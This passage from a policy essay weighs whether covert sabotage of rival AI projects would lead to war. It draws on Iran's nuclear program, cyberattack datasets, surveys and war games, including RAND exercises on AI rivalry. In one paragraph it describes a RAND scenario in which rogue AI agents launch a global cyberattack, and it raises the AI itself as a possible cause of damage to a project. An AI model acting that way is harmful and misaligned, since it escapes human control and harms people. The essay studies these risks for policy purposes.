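Nobody can observe an Iran that faced the same sanctions and enemies but no sabotage. Suppose the chance of a major war was 10% each year without sabotage, and that sabotage, if it worked, cut it to 5%. Fifteen years of peace would then have a 46% chance if sabotage worked and a 21% chance if it made no difference. Someone who began 50% confident that sabotage reduced the risk should be about 69% confident after those fifteen years. But a war in the sixteenth year is twice as likely if sabotage made no difference, so it would lower that confidence to about 53%, close to where it started.

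Other countries are poor comparisons for Iran. North Korea built a bomb, and American sabotage apparently failed to reach its weapons program, but the country also bordered China and could destroy much of Seoul with artillery. Iraq expanded its secret weapons effort after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which supports the idea that attacks make a government more determined, though Israel attacked openly. Libya gave up its program after spies exposed it, but that program was far less advanced than Iran's.

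Iranian records might settle some of the disagreement. They could show whether leaders chose to enrich uranium to 60% because of the explosion or had already planned it, and whether any of them wanted to build a bomb but found they couldn't. Israeli records might show whether ministers ever called off a strike because sabotage was working. Until historians can read such records, claims that sabotage prevented a war in 2012 or caused one in 2025 depend mostly on guesses about what people would otherwise have done.

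### How an AI rival would differ

Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the countries attacking it. They could sabotage its program expecting it to respond by blocking websites and wiping office computers, and they could bomb it if sabotage failed. A country that sabotaged an American or Chinese AI project could not count on such a mild response. Even Iran caused a worldwide fuel crisis once its leaders thought their government's survival was in danger.

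Nuclear weapons might also keep a conflict over AI from escalating as far as the one over Iran did. Israel and the United States moved from sabotage to bombing because they could survive Iran's retaliation. Neither Washington nor Beijing could be sure of surviving retaliation by the other, so sabotage between them might lead to more sabotage but not to bombing. But the saboteur would then have no stronger option if sabotage failed, and the threat of worse to come, which may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, would be less believable.

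Iran's slow pace also helped its attackers. It enriched uranium to 60% for four years without making a bomb and used the stockpile to bargain, which left time for several rounds of talks. An AI developer that responded to sabotage by automating its research faster might leave no time for talks.

Iran's experience is a better guide to what might happen if the United States and China jointly tried to stop a weaker holdout state from building superintelligence. Even then, their cooperation may not last. In 2010 China and Russia voted for UN sanctions on Iran, but in September 2026 both opposed reporting it to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new sanctions are unlikely because both countries can veto them.

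A dispute like the one over the cameras at Karaj could arise under MIRI's draft treaty. The information its inspectors passed to Washington and Beijing could also show a saboteur where to strike. If a data center failed soon after an inspection, its owners would probably suspect the inspectors, even if they were not involved. To preserve the inspectors' access, a coalition would have to convince the holdout state that their reports were not helping anyone plan an attack, and under the draft treaty's rules that might not be true.

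## What records, experiments and war games show about escalation

Iran answered malware and killings with limited attacks of its own, but one country's behavior can't establish a rule. Researchers have looked for a wider pattern in archives, counts of cyberattacks, surveys and war games. Most of this work suggests that covert attacks rarely lead to war, but very little of it covers attacks on something a nuclear power thought it needed to survive.

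### Rivals who kept each other's secrets

A government that catches a rival fighting secretly often helps hide the rival's involvement. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson used declassified records to find out why, comparing foreign interventions from the Spanish Civil War to the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

Soviet pilots began flying jets against American aircraft over Korea in November 1950. Moscow dressed them in Chinese uniforms and kept them away from areas where Americans might capture a pilot who bailed out. The disguise failed, partly because the Americans heard the pilots speaking Russian on the radio. In July 1952 a US intelligence estimate described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union, but neither Moscow nor Washington told the public.

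Carson thinks both governments feared a larger war. If American leaders had announced the Soviet role, they would have faced demands to strike back, perhaps at Soviet territory. Moscow hid its pilots and Washington kept the secret, which also showed each side that the other wanted to keep the war limited. Carson finds similar behavior in Vietnam, where China sent about 320,000 soldiers to help the North in the late 1960s and American officials said little about them in public.

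The records are good evidence of motive because officials wrote many of them for each other. But Carson studied only a few wars, and he argues that leaders keep a rival's secret when they fear escalation, so silence isn't guaranteed. The secret fighting also took place in third countries. Losing jets over Korea did not make the United States much weaker, so its leaders could keep quiet about it.

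Sabotage on a country's own soil is a closer comparison. In July 1916 German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbor that was supplying Germany's enemies. When Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war the following April, he listed German spying and plots against American industry among his complaints, though submarine attacks on ships mattered far more. More recently, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 34 suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before. European governments arrested suspects and expelled diplomats, but none responded with military force. This is evidence that a nuclear-armed alliance can put up with physical sabotage, although the targets were mostly warehouses, cables and the like, whose loss European countries could bear.

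### Counting cyberattacks

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built the best-known dataset of cyberattacks between rival states. They started with a list of rivals, searched public reports for attacks by one government on another, and rated the severity of each. In their first study, covering 2001 to 2011, they found about 110 incidents. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had attacked each other this way, and most of the attacks did little damage.

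*Cyber Strategy* (2018), written with Benjamin Jensen, extended the count to 192 incidents between 2000 and 2014. Most drew no visible response. When a rival did respond, it usually used another cyber operation of similar or lower severity. Only 11 of the 192 incidents, about 6%, seem to have produced a concession.

Cyberattacks can also replace more destructive attacks. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. American officials told reporters that the military had attacked Iranian computer systems instead. No war followed, though nobody can know whether the air strikes would have started one.

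None of the 192 incidents is known to have started a war. If each carried the same independent risk of doing so, that record is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 1.5% per attack. At that risk, a campaign of 50 attacks would have about a 53% chance of starting at least one war.

The bigger problem is that few of the incidents resemble an attack on a superintelligence project. Most involved stolen data or disrupted websites, and Stuxnet was one of very few that wrecked equipment in a program its owner valued highly. If there were only three such attacks, the fact that none led to war would be consistent with a risk of war as high as 63% per attack. Attackers also choose their targets, and they may have avoided the ones most likely to provoke a war.

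Victims and attackers keep many cyberattacks secret. These attacks presumably caused no open crisis, so counting them would make cyberattacks look safer. But some victims may also have retaliated in secret, and leaving that retaliation out would make cyberattacks look less dangerous than they were.

AI could make the record of past cyber operations a less reliable guide to escalation. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If cyberattacks stayed below the threshold of war partly because they accomplished little, more powerful attacks may cross it.

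### Asking Americans how they would retaliate

Surveys can separate the method of an attack from the damage it does, which is rarely possible with historical cases. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack. Some read about a cyberattack, while others read about a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage. Those who read about the cyberattack favored weaker retaliation. People seem to regard a cyberattack as a different kind of act, even when the damage is the same.

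Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin give another explanation in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023). Their experiment varied the method and damage of an attack, how certain the government was about who did it, and when the government found out. They found that secrecy mattered most. People were less eager to retaliate when they were unsure whom to blame. Support for retaliation was high whether the damage was large or small.

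If Kreps and Schneider are right, even an openly acknowledged cyberattack on a data center should provoke less anger than a missile. But if Hedgecock and Sukin are right, much of that advantage depends on doubt about who attacked, and it would shrink if the attacker used sabotage as an explicit warning, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest.

Neither experiment tested heads of government, who would have secret intelligence and advisers. This may matter less than expected, because a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that political elites and ordinary people usually react similarly in the same experiments. A more serious problem is that the respondents had nothing to lose. It is easier to say that a country should hold back than to hold back while a rival appears to be destroying the country's last chance to keep up. Surveys of Americans also can't show how Chinese leaders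 would react.

### War games with cyber weapons

Schneider studied a series of war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Officials and experts played through a crisis with a powerful rival. In five of the six games, players held back their cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, because they thought a cyberattack might escalate the crisis. But when the other side attacked the players' networks, they mostly didn't respond.

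These players were more afraid of using cyberattacks than of suffering them. If real governments behave the same way, they may be slow to carry out threatened sabotage, even though the victim would probably tolerate it.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a larger game with 580 players, which they report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed neighbor. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbor's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system had a weakness, and others had both or neither.

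In the war games, teams that discovered a cyber weakness in their nuclear forces generally didn't launch, though many strategists had feared that a government in that position would use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. The teams with a cyber weapon worried the researchers more, because they grew overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams with a weakness wanted to let junior commanders or machines order a launch, which makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

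This game is the most relevant of the general war games because its target was something a country depends on for survival. Fear made players less reckless than strategists expected, and confidence made them more reckless. A government confident that it could sabotage a rival's AI project might likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid. A government that found foreign malware in a leading AI lab might also wonder whether the intruder had reached other systems, including the government's nuclear command system.

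The larger game also had limits. Its 580 players worked in teams of about five, so they produced little more than a hundred results, or fewer than 30 for each of the four situations. The players also did not have to live with the consequences of their decisions after the game ended, and they had not lost anyone they knew.

The Republic of Agora (2025) describes games with much deadlier cyberattacks. In one, an attack burst the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran was responsible. In another, hackers poisoned thousands through a Chicago water plant as American forces were mobilizing to help Taiwan, and the agencies had low confidence about who had done it. At the end of each game, players gave mixed answers when asked whether they were at war. Even when an attack causes mass deaths, people don't agree on how serious an escalation it is.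 That ambiguity may give leaders room to hold back, but it also makes their response harder for the attacker to predict.

### Games about advanced AI

Games about AI rivalry are newer and have produced less precise results. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play two governments and two AI companies for four or five hours. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that fall behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader. This shows that players can find such action reasonable, but without a count of how often it happened, we can't estimate the odds.

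RAND has run the largest series of these games. Girven, who works on it, reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is 13 or 14 players per run. The players act as senior American officials and recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which spies report that China has started a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed the AGI threshold itself and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedures allow. They also took more seriously options that might help American AI but make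 a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

The players held these beliefs before the game, so the game can't show that the beliefs caused the aggression. People who already favored confrontation may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. Researchers could test whether the beliefs cause aggression by telling half the teams in their briefing that AI advantages last and the other half that they fade.

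*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. The players badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack in order to choose a response. A government investigating damage to its AI project might likewise have to determine whether the cause was a foreign saboteur, an ordinary fault or the AI itself, and only the first would justify retaliating against another country.

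RAND has since built a two-player game called Breakwater, which it presented in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* in April 2026. It is easier to repeat than a game that needs 13 people, and this research needs repetition most. It also has a player make the rival's decisions, unlike an exercise in which everyone advises the same president.

### When leaders might attack first

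Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, use theories of preventive war rather than games to study the question. Clark (2025) quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The risk is highest if leaders expect AI to soon and permanently give explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages to whichever country gets it first. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a lagging country can still hope to catch up. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that no single attack looks worthwhile. This is close to the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed.

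Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. The working paper described this finding in terms of preventive war, while the abstract of the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers more broadly to preventive attacks. Burdette and Demelash based these judgments on theory and history and did not give a numerical probability.

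The finding about monopolies is a problem for MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. The greater danger may be that a country that already has such an AI attacks a rival that is about to get one. It would know what it stood to lose, and might be strong enough to attack with little harm to itself. If so, the threat of sabotage would constrain the country in second place most and help the leader stay ahead.

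Covert sabotage changes two of the four variables. It costs less than bombing, which makes an attack more tempting, but it also works less well, especially against a project that can recover from saved copies. The other two variables depend on what leaders believe about AI and about each other. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely. Keeping them uninformed isn't an option under MAIM, because leaders must understand the danger well enough to be deterred.

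### Promises that a winner could break

In Schram's model, limited attacks help because a rising state can't make binding promises. James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995 as one of the main reasons rational governments fight wars. The model's relevance to AI depends on whether the loser of an AI race would have to rely on the winner's promises.

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives reasons to think a nuclear power would not. To disarm one, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, using thousands of parts and procedures that it could never test together. Better AI doesn't remove that uncertainty, and the defender can add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, since a desperate country could smuggle in bombs the way criminals smuggle drugs.

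Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one that only wants to dominate it. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, they wouldn't need American promises to feel safe, and would have little reason to start a war over an American AI project.

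The same auction makes sabotage dangerous if the victim disagrees. A government that thinks its survival depends on its AI project would bid very high to protect it, perhaps higher than the saboteur would to stop it. Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not. He cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because the alternative looked worse to them, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in AI might feel similarly.

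Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Limited attacks are harder to deter because they seem to risk few losses and to be easy to hide, and a small conflict can grow into a large one. He advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious rival unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if it is discovered. He is also somewhat hopeful about promises, which work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well.

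*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how the commitment problem can lead two countries to sabotage each other even if both would rather avoid it. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If the two countries expect to meet again, fear of a long exchange of sabotage can hold them back, but only if the chance of another round is at least a third. If a breakthrough raised the payoff for sabotaging alone from 4 to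 20, that chance would have to be at least about 89%, and there may be no next round if one side can win the race for good.

Root finds that such "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. In the invented example, if those risks cut the gain from sabotaging alone from 4 to 2, a country that expects restraint does better by showing restraint too. The two countries could still end up sabotaging each other if neither trusts the other, so they would first need some way to reassure each other.

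### If survival seemed to depend on the project

Governments have usually shown restraint after attacks they could tolerate. The stakes were sometimes high, as in Korea, where a terrible war might have become a nuclear one, but no American leader thought that Soviet pilots over the Yalu River were about to destroy the United States. A nuclear power that saw its AI project as its last protection against domination might react very differently. That would change how to interpret each body of evidence, though not always in the same direction.

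| Evidence | What the target usually stood to lose | Likely shift if the victim thought its survival depended on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Carson's covert wars | Soldiers, aircraft or influence in another country | Either way: more reason to avoid a wider war, less willingness to let attacks continue |
| Cyber incident data | Data, money or a website | Towards stronger retaliation |
| Survey experiments | Nothing real | Towards stronger retaliation, especially if the attacker was known |
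| Cyber and nuclear war games | Control of nuclear forces, within a game | A smaller shift, because the stakes were already very high |
| RAND's AI exercises | A lead over China, within a game | Towards aggression, as among players who expected a lasting advantage |
| Burdette and Demelash | Depends on the scenario | Towards preventive attack, but less so if leaders feared nuclear war more |

Carson's evidence could support predictions of either restraint or escalation, because silence helps only a victim that has time to wait. If an attack sets a project back by a week, the victim can say nothing, repair the damage and continue. If it believes that another attack will make it lose the race, keeping the secret protects the attacker and gains the victim nothing. It might then expose the sabotage to win public support for retaliation, the pressure that Truman's officials wanted to avoid.

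The damage sabotage does therefore matters as much as how highly the victim values the project. The covert attacks that seem feasible today would probably delay an AI developer by days or weeks, and a government that expects to recover does not need to risk war. The risk of war rises if attacks become effective enough to decide the race, and a government would need attacks that effective to prevent superintelligence.
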